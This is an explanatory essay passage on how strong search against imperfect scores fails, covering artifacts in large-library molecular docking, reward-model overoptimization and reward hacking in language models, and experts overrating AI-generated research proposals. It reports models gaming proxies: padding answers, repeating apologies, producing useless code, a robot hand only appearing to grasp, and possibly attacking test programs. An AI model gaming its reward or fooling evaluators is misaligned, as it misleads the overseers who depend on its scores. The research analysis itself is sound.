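Lyu and colleagues also simulated the problem, drawing ordinary scores from a normal distribution and artifact scores from one of two other distributions. In both versions, artifacts came to dominate the top ranks as the library grew. The simulation shows the effect a few high-scoring artifacts would have, but the evidence that they exist comes from the real screens.

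### Picking from further down the list

One remedy is to pick molecules from further down the ranking as well as from the top, which Lyu and colleagues call rank-spreading. Chemists who can afford to test 100 molecules pick 20 from each of five ranges: the top 100, ranks 101 to 1,000, and so on down to rank 1,000,000. In the simulation, this cut the share of artifacts among the picks from the larger libraries from 100% to between 25% and 50%. Quantilization uses a similar idea.

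Skipping the molecules with the best scores loses little if slightly lower scores predict binding just as well, as they seem to for the D4 and σ2 receptors. Chemists had earlier tested about 500 molecules from across the range of scores for each receptor. The hit rate (the share of tested molecules that bind) rose with the score and then levelled off. In a very large screen, hundreds of thousands of molecules can have scores in the range where the hit rate is flat.

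Spreading the picks across ranks would still leave artifacts among them. In the 0.001% illustration, the 10,000 artifacts would fill the first three ranges and account for 60 of the 100 picks. But the other 40 would be genuine candidates, whereas the top 100 contained none. If a quarter of those 40 bound, the chemists would have 10 new ligands and 90 failures, which many drug projects would count as a success.

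Later work shows roughly where in the ranking to pick molecules. In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) compared hit rates from past screens against D4, σ2 and the bacterial enzyme AmpC β-lactamase. A cutoff at about the top 1 in 100,000 gave the best hit rate, and in their experience artifacts start to appear within the top 1 in a million. In a library of 13.2 billion, the top 1 in a million is 13,200 molecules, so a laboratory that took the top few hundred would be picking only from the range where artifacts are a risk.

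### A second scorer with different gaps

Chemists can also rescore the top molecules with another method. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested this on AmpC, which helps bacteria resist antibiotics. The second method, FACTS, estimates the effect of the surrounding water differently from the first. A genuine ligand should score reasonably well under both methods, while a molecule that owes its rank to a flaw in one scoring function should be an outlier under the other.

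The chemists first tried FACTS on more than 1,400 molecules they had already tested against AmpC. It marked 268 as outliers, and 262 of those had shown no activity, according to Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a blog post on the study. They then made 128 untested high-scoring molecules, of which FACTS flagged 39 as likely artifacts. None of those 39 detectably inhibited the enzyme, while 51 of the other 89 did.

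If the chemists had discarded the 39 suspect compounds instead of making them, they would never have learned whether the flag was right. Bail decisions have the same gap in feedback.

Flagging excludes some good molecules. Zero hits in 39 is compatible with a true hit rate of up to about 7%, and six of the 268 earlier outliers had been active. Across nine proteins with existing test results, FACTS flagged no strong ligand for six and wrongly flagged one for each of the other three. Molecules that pass the check can also fail, as 38 of the 89 unflagged ones did. Many of these were probably ordinary false hits, a problem that Lyu and colleagues say rank-spreading doesn't solve either.

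FACTS helped because its blind spots differed from the docking program's. The ten reviewers in the worked model all overlooked the same substation, so their extra scores did not help in this way.

A different method isn't always a good check, even when it needs more computing. The same study tried GBMV, which is slower than FACTS. Practical Fragments reports that GBMV caught at best 24 of the 39 artifacts and wrongly flagged 9 real ligands. Another slow method, AB-FEP, caught 37 and flagged no real ligands.

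AlphaFold 3, a deep-learning system that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, is a candidate for a second scorer. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) used it to predict how 489 molecules sit in a coronavirus protein. It placed roughly 70% of them correctly, compared with 40% for docking.

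They then applied its confidence scores to molecules that chemists had tested against AmpC, D4 and σ2. Those scores were worse than the docking scores at separating true hits from high-scoring false ones. Accuracy in predicting where a molecule sits did not carry over to predicting whether it binds. This resembles the fractionated expertise that Kahneman and Klein describe in people. Kim and colleagues still think combining the two approaches may help, because each provides a modest signal that the other lacks.

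### Unfamiliar molecules that worked

In the library of 3.5 million molecules already in stock, 0.42% are essentially identical to a natural product, metabolite or existing drug. In the make-on-request library of about 3 billion, only 0.000022% are, a 19,000-fold drop. Many chemists used to think, and Irwin and Shoichet had argued, that a good library should resemble these familiar molecules because proteins have evolved to recognise molecules like them. If that resemblance were what made screening work, the larger library should have performed badly.

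Lyu and colleagues measured resemblance between molecules on a scale where 1 means identical and random pairs score about 0.25. Top-ranking molecules from five large docking campaigns mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.35 against familiar molecules, and none reached 0.6. The molecules that bound were about as unfamiliar as those that failed. Rejecting every unfamiliar molecule would therefore have removed the real ligands along with the false hits.

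Larger libraries have also produced higher hit rates against AmpC, which the same research group has now screened with three libraries of increasing size. A hit here is any molecule with an inhibition constant up to about 400 micromolar (lower values mean stronger inhibition). The chemists tested 44 molecules from the library of 99 million, and 5 of them (11%) were hits.

*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports docking 1.7 billion molecules and testing 1,521 of them. *Virtual screening. Validated*, a commentary on the study, says the hit rate doubled to 22%, and that an equal-sized set of 44 from the larger screen had a hit rate of 48%. Mailhot and colleagues screened 13.2 billion molecules, and 106 of the 241 tested were hits (44%). Their own summary gives the three hit rates as 2%, 25% and 37%, in the same order.

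Potency improved too. Mailhot and colleagues compared 187 tested molecules from each of the two larger screens. Of these, 27 from the 13.2-billion-molecule library had inhibition constants below 13 micromolar, compared with 11 from the 1.7-billion-molecule library.

These comparisons have weaknesses. Hit rates in the 2025 study stabilized only after the chemists had tested several hundred molecules, so the smallest library's rate, based on 44, is unreliable. The group also knew AmpC better with each screen. Sindt, Bret and Rognan (2025), who were not part of the group, write that docking tools for very large libraries consistently show higher hit rates and potency in published reports, but published campaigns are unlikely to be a random sample.

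The chemists also used more than the score to choose which molecules to test. AmpC binds almost exclusively negatively charged molecules, so Mailhot and colleagues considered only those. In the screen of 1.7 billion molecules, these made up over 96% of the top-scoring group, and most of the others were artifacts. For the screen of 13.2 billion, the chemists also filtered the candidates and spread their picks evenly across roughly the top 1 in 250,000. The higher hit rates therefore support combining strong search with checks that don't rely on the score alone.

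Mailhot and colleagues also found that a less complete search could give better results. Their method docks a sample of the library, then moves step by step towards molecules that resemble the high scorers. In 100 repeat runs, stopping early did not lower the hit rate, and it raised the rate for the more potent inhibitors. They suggest that molecules from large families of high scorers, which this kind of search tends to find first, are more likely to be real hits than isolated ones.

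Results for the cannabinoid-2 receptor, a protein involved in immune responses and inflammation, are more mixed. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026) conclude that hit rate and potency improved with a library of 2.6 billion molecules instead of 7 million. But the overall hit rates were about the same, at roughly 17%, with 6 hits among 34 molecules from the smaller library and 49 among 290 from the larger one. The larger library had a higher hit rate only among the better-scoring molecules, and 34 is a small sample.

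The gain in potency was clearer. The best ligand from the larger library bound over 14 times as strongly as the best from the smaller one. Several of the larger library's hits acted on the receptor at nanomolar concentrations, while none of the smaller library's hits had a measurable effect on its function. The two screens used different structures of the receptor, which makes the comparison less certain.

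Rachman and colleagues deliberately picked molecules unlike any known cannabinoid ligand, and 71 of the 475 they tested across three screens bound the receptor. Chemists then modified three of the hits and made them 10 to 140 times as potent. Microscope images of two of the improved molecules showed them close to where docking had placed them, although one was the mirror image of the form docking had predicted. The group reported that the docking scores behind these results still correlated very weakly with binding.

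### Where the comparison with plan review breaks down

A molecule that fails to bind wastes the money spent on making and testing it. Its quality in the worked model is near 0, so when artifacts win, strong search is useless but no worse than picking at random. A flood barrier that fails in a storm would be closer to −5. Chemists can also make 100 picks and be content with a few successes, while a city that needs one barrier has one pick. Even if the city drew that pick at random from the spread of ranks in the simulation, it would build an artifact between a quarter and half of the time.

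Chemists can also risk failures to learn from them. They found the plateau by making hundreds of molecules across the range of scores, and they checked FACTS by making 39 molecules that they expected to fail. No city would build 39 suspect barriers to test a warning system. It could test the system on small projects, but its panel already judges those well.

Also, nobody adjusts the molecules in a docking library to suit the scoring function while the program scores them, so the docking results may understate the danger from a planner that learns from the panel's past verdicts.

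They may overstate it in another respect. Docking scores are a weak guide to binding even for ordinary molecules, and a scoring function can't detect that a molecule looks odd, as a human panel sometimes can. People already provide that second look in docking. The chemists who inspected the top σ2 molecules could recognise wrong tautomers because they had firm chemical grounds for saying which form a molecule takes, but a panel looking at a 40-kilometre barrier has much less to go on.

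## Reward models: scores that rise while quality falls

Developers of language models, unlike chemists with a docking library, can train the system that produces the candidates until its output scores higher. The score often comes from a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which of two new answers a person would prefer. Once people have compared thousands of pairs, the network can score millions of answers with little further effort.

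Developers search against a reward model by best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many adjustments, the language model may give answers it would almost never have given at the start.

KL divergence measures how far the optimised model has moved from the starting one. It is the sum of P(x)·log[P(x)/Q(x)] over all answers x, where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the optimised and starting models give x. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the optimised model favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and 10 for 60,000.

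### A fixed model in place of people

Human judges would be expensive to use throughout such a search, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated the score from this "gold" model as true quality (G). They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each proxy's score (M) and checked the results with the gold model. As search grew stronger, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

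They fitted a curve to each method, writing d for the square root of KL and R for the rise in gold score:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial, not from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

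The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where KL is four times as large. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at about 1,400 candidates. At 60,000 candidates the gain is only 7% below its peak, and erasing it entirely would take about 200 billion. The decline is slow because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

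Reinforcement learning also needs more KL than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same damage, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

The gold score peaked higher and later with larger reward models, because β fell smoothly as the proxies grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Using a larger language model to write the answers had less effect than one might expect, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

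### Why the gold score falls

Regressional Goodhart with independent, normally distributed errors would slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart for the fall, because optimisation moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length, and optimisation would then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. They had seen overlong answers in other experiments with the same setup.

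They reached this view largely by elimination. They expected causal Goodhart to look like the regressional kind in their data and thought their models were too weak for the adversarial kind. They did not run an experiment to separate the mechanisms, and they warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can manipulate the proxy on purpose.

### How much search the labels can support

More comparisons improved the gold score, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the possible answers have independent, normally distributed qualities with standard deviation σ, and a share p of them is relevant to any given prompt. A developer with m comparisons and a KL budget of K can then expect a gain of at most

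σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pm)})

The first term in the brackets limits how far the model can move from its average answer. The second reflects how much the developer can learn from the labels. A set of m comparisons involves at most 2m answers, about 2pm of them relevant, and the developer knows nothing about any other answers. Even the best of 2pm normal draws beats the average by only about √(2 log 2pm) standard deviations. Once K exceeds log 2pm, a larger budget can't raise the limit. The formula therefore predicts that the gains stop, but not that quality falls.

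Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The peak gain closely followed √(log m) as m, the number of comparisons, rose from 600 to 300,000. If the gain were strictly proportional to √(log m), this 500-fold increase would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log m fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

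### What a gold model leaves out about people

In both of these experiments, "true quality" is the score from another reward model, the gold model. If the gold model overrates confident answers, a search that produces them counts as a success. Gao and colleagues distinguish the gap between the proxy and the labels from the gap between the labels and what people want, and their experiments measure only the first. As an example of the second, they mention a simulated robot hand whose training rewarded it for only appearing to grasp a ball, because that satisfied the human judges. They also note that reward models may resemble one another, so the experiments would not reveal an error that the gold and proxy models share.

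In the flood city example, the gold model corresponds to the panel, and the proxy to an AI assistant that has learned to imitate the panel's scores. The experiments show that strong search can find schemes that the assistant scores higher than the panel would. They don't show whether the panel's own scores would overstate how well those schemes perform in a storm.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers often subtract a multiple of KL from the reward during training to keep the language model near its starting point. When Gao and colleagues varied this penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalty worked like stopping training early, although they suspected this result was sensitive to their settings.

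*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a small KL divergence from the starting model does not guarantee that the reward model's errors stay small. Suppose the starting model's answers get a reward above t with probability 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. A developer trains the model to give answers with rewards above 1,000 one time in 100, and otherwise to behave as before. The starting model gave such answers one time in a billion, and their rewards average 1,500, so the average reward rises by about 15. The KL is only 0.15. If the model instead gives answers with rewards above 100,000 one time in 10,000, the average reward again rises by about 15, but the KL is only 0.0024.

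Going further into the tail can make the KL arbitrarily small for the same rise in reward. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a rise of 15 would require a KL of at least 112.5.

As with selection by threshold, these extreme answers need not be good. If error has a heavy tail and quality has a light tail, the optimised model can end up no better on average than the starting one. The proof shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training would produce one. The paper also proves that if quality and error both have light tails, error is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises quality without limit.

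Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso then examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one, Starling, to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's rewards for random tokens, whose distribution was ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against a base of 0.33, and was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by about 0.02. Picking the best of 1.7 million answers would use the same KL divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a heavier tail could still exist.

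These measurements are of rewards, not errors, and the two can behave differently. In *Whether or Where?*, the best-of-N study that supplied the limit on testing finite pools, Gui and colleagues also found that the spread of high scores was a poor guide to where limiting N would help, because you can't tell from the shape of the scores which high-scoring answers are wrong. This is a reason for caution about methods such as *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which uses the tail of the scores to set how aggressively it selects, although Gui and colleagues did not test it.

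If real reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, the gold score in Gao's experiment should not have fallen. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the independence assumption fails, because pushing for high error may bring out features that people dislike. Overlong answers would fit this explanation as well as the extremal one, since padding both raises the score and lowers the quality. The paper does not rule out that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, had heavier-tailed errors than the open models.

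### Errors among the highest-scored answers

When the highest-scoring of N = 64 answers is chosen, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. Gui and colleagues use this concentration to work out when more search can do harm. Let Q(u) be the average quality of answers at score rank u, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The winner's expected quality is the average of Q(u) weighted by N·u^(N−1), which puts more weight near u = 1 as N grows. They prove that the curve of expected quality against N can't have more turning points than Q. If average quality rises with score all the way to the top, more search never lowers the winner's expected quality.

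*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning. It compares a reward model that reverses the order of the best answers with one that reverses the order of the worst, and finds that mistakes about the best answers do far more damage. A reward model that ranks the best answers correctly can guide training well even if it misranks the bad ones.

Wrong answers can also win at high n if their scores are lower on average but vary more, like the harder-to-judge bad plans described earlier. For normally distributed scores, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates that the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

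n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

where μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong.

Suppose right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average one point higher than wrong answers' scores. Then n* is about 270,000 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2, about 260 if it is 1.3, and about 7 if it is 1.5. Over this range, the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one falls only from 74% to 71%. The formula for n* is a rough approximation, especially for small n.

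Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in public data, with 13 reward models, five kinds of task and 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, the answers with the top eighth of scores were worse than average. For one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and fell by 6 percentage points by N = 32. For three others it fell from the start, by 8 to 17 points, so picking an answer at random would have been better than picking the highest-scoring one. One of those three had 340 billion parameters, so size alone didn't prevent the failure.

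The other tasks showed no such failure. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, none of four reward models showed a statistically clear fall in quality when given both question and answer. One did when given only the answers. But hiding the question in a different way produced no clear fall, so the changed format, rather than the missing question, may have caused the fall.

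Ordinary pairwise accuracy also did better in the real data than the normal example suggests. It predicted which combinations would benefit from a lower N about as well as a measure of quality among the top scores did. But the top-score measure also shows how large N can be before quality starts to fall.

These results suggest that a fall in quality is not certain. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the rise and later fall inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which a fall must happen, but a real reward model may not meet them, or may meet them only at an N larger than a developer would use.

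### Learned verifiers and running the program

Code gives researchers a better measure of quality than a gold model because they can run a program and check its output. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compared this kind of check with a learned verifier, a model that predicts whether a program is correct without running it.

Each of the 60 tasks had a hidden program of four steps, built from six operations such as adding 1 or squaring. A candidate's quality was the fraction of eight test inputs on which it gave the right output, and a random candidate averaged 0.079. The learned verifier was a linear model that counted operations and neighbouring pairs of operations, trained on 1,000 labelled programs per task. When the verifier was used to choose the winner, quality peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.10 at n = 2,048. Quality reached 0.83 when the winner was chosen by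 running the programs instead.

The experiment is small, and its design favours execution because the same test results define quality and choose the winner. This makes 0.83 the best score any verifier could have achieved with those candidates. The learned verifier was deliberately crude, and even at n = 2,048 its choices were still slightly better than random.

Reddy M and Karmakar also repeated the test with about 10 billion possible programs instead of about 46,000, and the fall did not reappear. The crude verifier's quality levelled off, at 0.191 for n = 256 and 0.184 for n = 4,096, a difference that could easily be chance. A stronger learned verifier kept improving up to n = 4,096, where it reached 0.357, but the share it captured of what execution could find fell from 94% to 59%.

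They then used language models to judge real code, with up to 32 candidates per problem. On one set of Python problems, as the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the quality of the weaker judge's choices fell from 84% to 73% of what selecting by execution would have achieved. The stronger judge's share fell from 86% to 82%, which was not statistically significant. The more capable judge was therefore more robust here, though the survey warns that better reasoning doesn't always make an evaluator more robust.

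Ordinary code was enough to fool the weaker judge. For each problem, Reddy M and Karmakar took 32 ordinary attempts and picked the one this judge overrated most. The judge overrated these picks by 0.53 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also asked a language model to write subtly wrong code, but most of it turned out to be right, so that part of the experiment provides little evidence about deliberate attacks.

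When the judge's scores were adjusted to match test results on average, the typical error fell by 30%, but the worst overestimates grew from 0.52 to 0.76. The judge had scored most programs too low, so the adjustment raised scores across the board, including those that were already too high.

In the artificial tasks, running and labeling 150 programs that the verifier had selected improved it more than doing the same with 1,500 random ones, much as records of high-scoring plans reveal more exploits in the worked model. The advantage held in the larger artificial test but not for real code, where one verifier had to cover many different problems. Reddy M and Karmakar could not explain the difference.

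The city can't test a 40-kilometre barrier by running it, as it could with code. It can simulate a storm, but the simulation is another model with its own errors. Reddy M and Karmakar note that even with code, a capable system might attack the program that runs the tests, though none of the exploits they found did this.

### Training against a frozen score

Reinforcement learning can turn a small error in a reward model into persistent behavior in the language model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model kept producing apologies until training collapsed.

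In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a model on legal questions raised its proxy score from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points. The logged KL at step 45 was only 0.007. Training software often reports KL per token, so this figure may not be comparable with best-of-n figures, but accuracy had fallen even though the logged KL was low.

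Developers can retrain the reward model as the language model changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd·log k to the final gold score. Each extra round therefore adds less than the one before. Retraining does not remove the loss from ordinary regressional error.

Reddy M and Karmakar tested retraining on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that wrote short Python programs over 400 training steps. They ran the same training with four sources of reward and measured quality by the programs' test results. "Peak" is the best average over a short stretch of training, and "final" is the average over the last 25 steps.

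| Source of reward | Final proxy score | Peak quality | Final quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model, never retrained | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Learned model, retrained on a language model's verdicts | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Learned model, retrained on test results | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Test results themselves | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

The run with the highest final proxy score had by far the lowest quality, and its programs had shrunk to about 17 tokens of useless code. Retraining the reward model every 25 steps, with labels for 10% of the recent programs, prevented most of that drop in quality. Labels from real test results worked better than a language model's verdicts, which differed from the test results by 0.32 on average.

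Quality also fell from 0.69 to 0.46 when the reward was the test results. Errors in a learned score can't explain that fall, so some of the decline in the other runs may also come from chance or the training method. Each row describes a single run, and repeating the runs could change the differences between rows.

Reddy M and Karmakar had also hoped that the errors found at each retraining would warn of a growing gap between proxy score and quality. In the run retrained on test results, the errors and the gap were almost uncorrelated (0.06). Retraining reduced the damage, but the errors it found did not give a usable warning.

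## Research proposals scored by experts and then carried out

Finding out whether a research proposal works can take months, so few studies have compared experts' opinions of proposals with the results of the research. Two linked studies did this for proposals about prompting, which means changing an LLM's instructions to get better answers. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked experts to score proposals from researchers and from an AI system. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had other researchers carry out 43 of the proposals and asked experts to score the finished projects.

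A proposal's score corresponds to M. The finished project's score is the closest available measure of G, although it is also a human judgement.

### How the AI ideas reached the experts

The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving factual accuracy. The prompts listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them, but it repeated them anyway. Removing near-duplicates left about 200 ideas per topic. New ideas became rarer as sampling went on, so a longer run would mostly have produced more repeats.

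Claude then compared the remaining ideas in pairs over five rounds, with ideas that had similar scores paired together. The researchers had tested this method on conference papers rewritten as proposals. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

The search was mild compared with the worked model. The ranker chose 49 ideas from about 1,400 distinct ones, or roughly one in 29. It also selected for Claude's approval rather than the experts', and the two had little in common. The ranker agreed with the experts' scores for the ideas in the study 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the researchers picked 49 ideas from the same pool by hand, and only 17 matched the ranker's choices.

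For comparison, 49 researchers wrote one proposal each. Most of them (37) thought of the idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a 2026 survey, contrasts the extensive sampling on the AI side with the single idea from each person. It recommends that future studies report how many proposals they generated and how they selected among them.

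The 79 expert reviewers did not know which proposals came from AI. For novelty, they gave the AI proposals chosen by the ranker an average of 5.62 out of 10 and the human proposals 4.86. The AI proposals also scored higher on expected effectiveness, but that difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

### The same ideas before and after the work

For the second study, Si and colleagues recruited researchers who named their preferred topics and then received a randomly chosen idea on one of them. Neither the researchers nor the later reviewers knew whether a person or an AI system had written the idea. Of the 43 researchers who finished, 19 carried out a human idea and 24 carried out an AI idea. Each spent 103 hours on average and submitted code and a four-page paper. A new group of 58 reviewers then wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project.

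| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On the later review form, an effectiveness score of 3 means a method did about as well as existing ones, and 5 means mixed results. The average AI idea scored between the two. An overall score of 4 means rejection from a major AI conference, so the average project in both groups would have been rejected.

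After execution, the AI ideas' overall score fell by 1.98 points and the human ideas' by 0.63. The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four criteria. They also ended up scoring lower than the human ideas on all four, but none of those differences was significant when each idea counted once. Some were significant when each review counted separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The study therefore provides good evidence that the experts had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but much weaker evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

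The scores were also poor predictors of which ideas would succeed. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between expected and later effectiveness was 0.17. For excitement it was −0.32, so ideas that experts found more exciting tended, if anything, to produce less exciting projects. These figures are imprecise because there were only 24 ideas. The rough 95% intervals are −0.25 to 0.54 for effectiveness and −0.64 to 0.09 for excitement.

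The experts did no better at predicting the effectiveness of individual human ideas. The correlation between expected and later effectiveness was 0.02, even though the averages were close, at 4.83 and 4.78. A city that checked only whether its panel's errors averaged zero would have been satisfied with these reviewers.

Part of the reason is that the experts disagreed with one another. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers in half and used one half to identify the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed with that division 56.1% of the time. On the same test, agreement was 71.9% for reviews of papers on language models at a major conference, where reviewers could see results.

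### What reviewers saw only in the finished projects

Many reviewers assumed that the proposed method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that success was hard to predict. A score given on that condition measures how valuable the idea would be if it worked, rather than predicting how well it will do. If the flood panel scored barriers this way, a barrier that was very likely to fail could still score highly because it would protect so much of the coast if it held.

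After the proposals were carried out, nearly all the reviewers considered the measured results. One AI idea, a layered method for making a model's replies more empathetic, did little better than a basic instruction to show empathy.

The later reviewers also noticed faults that did not depend on the results. They criticised missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measures of success and heavy computing requirements. The first reviewers could have caught some of these faults, because the proposals included step-by-step experiment plans. In the terms used for the flood panel, they failed to weigh information they had. They spent about half an hour on each review, while the later reviewers spent just over 50 minutes and also had the code.

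### Luck, strictness and changes along the way

Regression to the mean explains part of the fall. Under regressional Goodhart, very high scores should drop on a second look, and the AI ideas started higher. The experts' scores were not used to choose the ideas, so selection could have inflated those scores only if Claude and the experts made the same errors. But the AI ideas seem to have benefited from chance when the researchers drew proposals to carry out.

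In the 2024 study, expected effectiveness averaged 5.48 for the AI ideas the ranker chose, 5.57 for the AI ideas picked by hand and 5.10 for the human ideas. The AI ideas that researchers later completed had averaged 6.00, and the human ones 4.83. If chance alone made these averages differ from those of the wider groups, new reviewers would have scored the same AI proposals 0.4 or 0.5 lower on average and the human proposals about 0.3 higher. This would account for roughly two-fifths of the gap between the two groups' changes in effectiveness.

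Luck in the initial scores would explain almost none of the gap in novelty. Before execution, the completed AI ideas had averaged 5.78 for novelty, close to the averages of 5.62 and 5.78 for the two full groups of AI ideas. After execution, the completed AI ideas' novelty score fell by more than a point, while the human score barely changed.

The human ideas are a useful control because stricter standards after execution would have affected both groups. Their overall score fell by 0.63. If stricter reviewing caused that drop, it still leaves 1.35 points of the AI ideas' fall unexplained. On the other three criteria, the human averages hardly changed. Reviewers may have become stricter about faults that are more common in AI ideas, but that would mean the first reviewers had overlooked those faults.

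Poor execution could have made the ideas look worse than they were. People who carried out AI ideas spent fewer hours on average than those who carried out human ideas (94, compared with 113), though they reported knowing their topics slightly better. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Si and colleagues checked every proposed change and allowed only changes to experimental details, such as datasets or models. Human ideas had 2.9 changes on average and AI ideas had 3.1.

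For six proposals, all of them AI ideas, the researchers replaced the planned human evaluations with automatic ones to save time and money. One of these proposals had planned to recruit native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer had praised as a possible major contribution. After execution, a reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Leaving out all six ideas made no real difference to the results, since the remaining AI ideas still lost 1.92 points for effectiveness.

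Those promises resemble the flood planner's technical appendices. An AI system can add an expensive study to a proposal without having to pay for it, and reviewers may give the proposal credit for work that nobody can afford. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist, according to the researcher assigned to the proposal.

The effect of dropouts is harder to assess. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. One had an idea too vague to carry out, and the others gave personal reasons. If some of them actually quit because their idea seemed unpromising, the completed projects would make whichever group lost more of its weak ideas look better than it was.

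### Wording or unfamiliarity

The AI proposals also differed from the human ones in how they were written and how original they seemed, and the study can't fully separate these two explanations.

Claude's prose might have made weak ideas sound better, an advantage that would disappear after execution because people wrote all the final papers. Si and colleagues had tried to prevent such an advantage by using an LLM to rewrite every proposal in the same style. In a small test, experts trying to tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than chance. But the rewriting was meant to preserve content, and the AI proposals were longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902. The extra detail could have made them more persuasive.

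Length alone probably has a modest effect on experts' judgements. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared research proposals from different language models. When two models had similar ratings, the experts preferred the longer proposal in 53% to 59% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. Their overall judgements of a proposal agreed especially closely with their ratings of its specificity. Specific plans may be better, but a model can also make a plan specific by adding details that may not work.

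The experts may have overrated the AI ideas because those ideas were unfamiliar. This would be an extremal effect, in which the experts' sense of what works fails on ideas unlike those they know. The AI ideas did score higher for novelty before execution, but every idea concerned prompting, and the reviewers said they knew the topics fairly well. One test would be whether scores fell most for the most novel ideas, but the published correlations compare each criterion before execution only with the same criterion afterwards.

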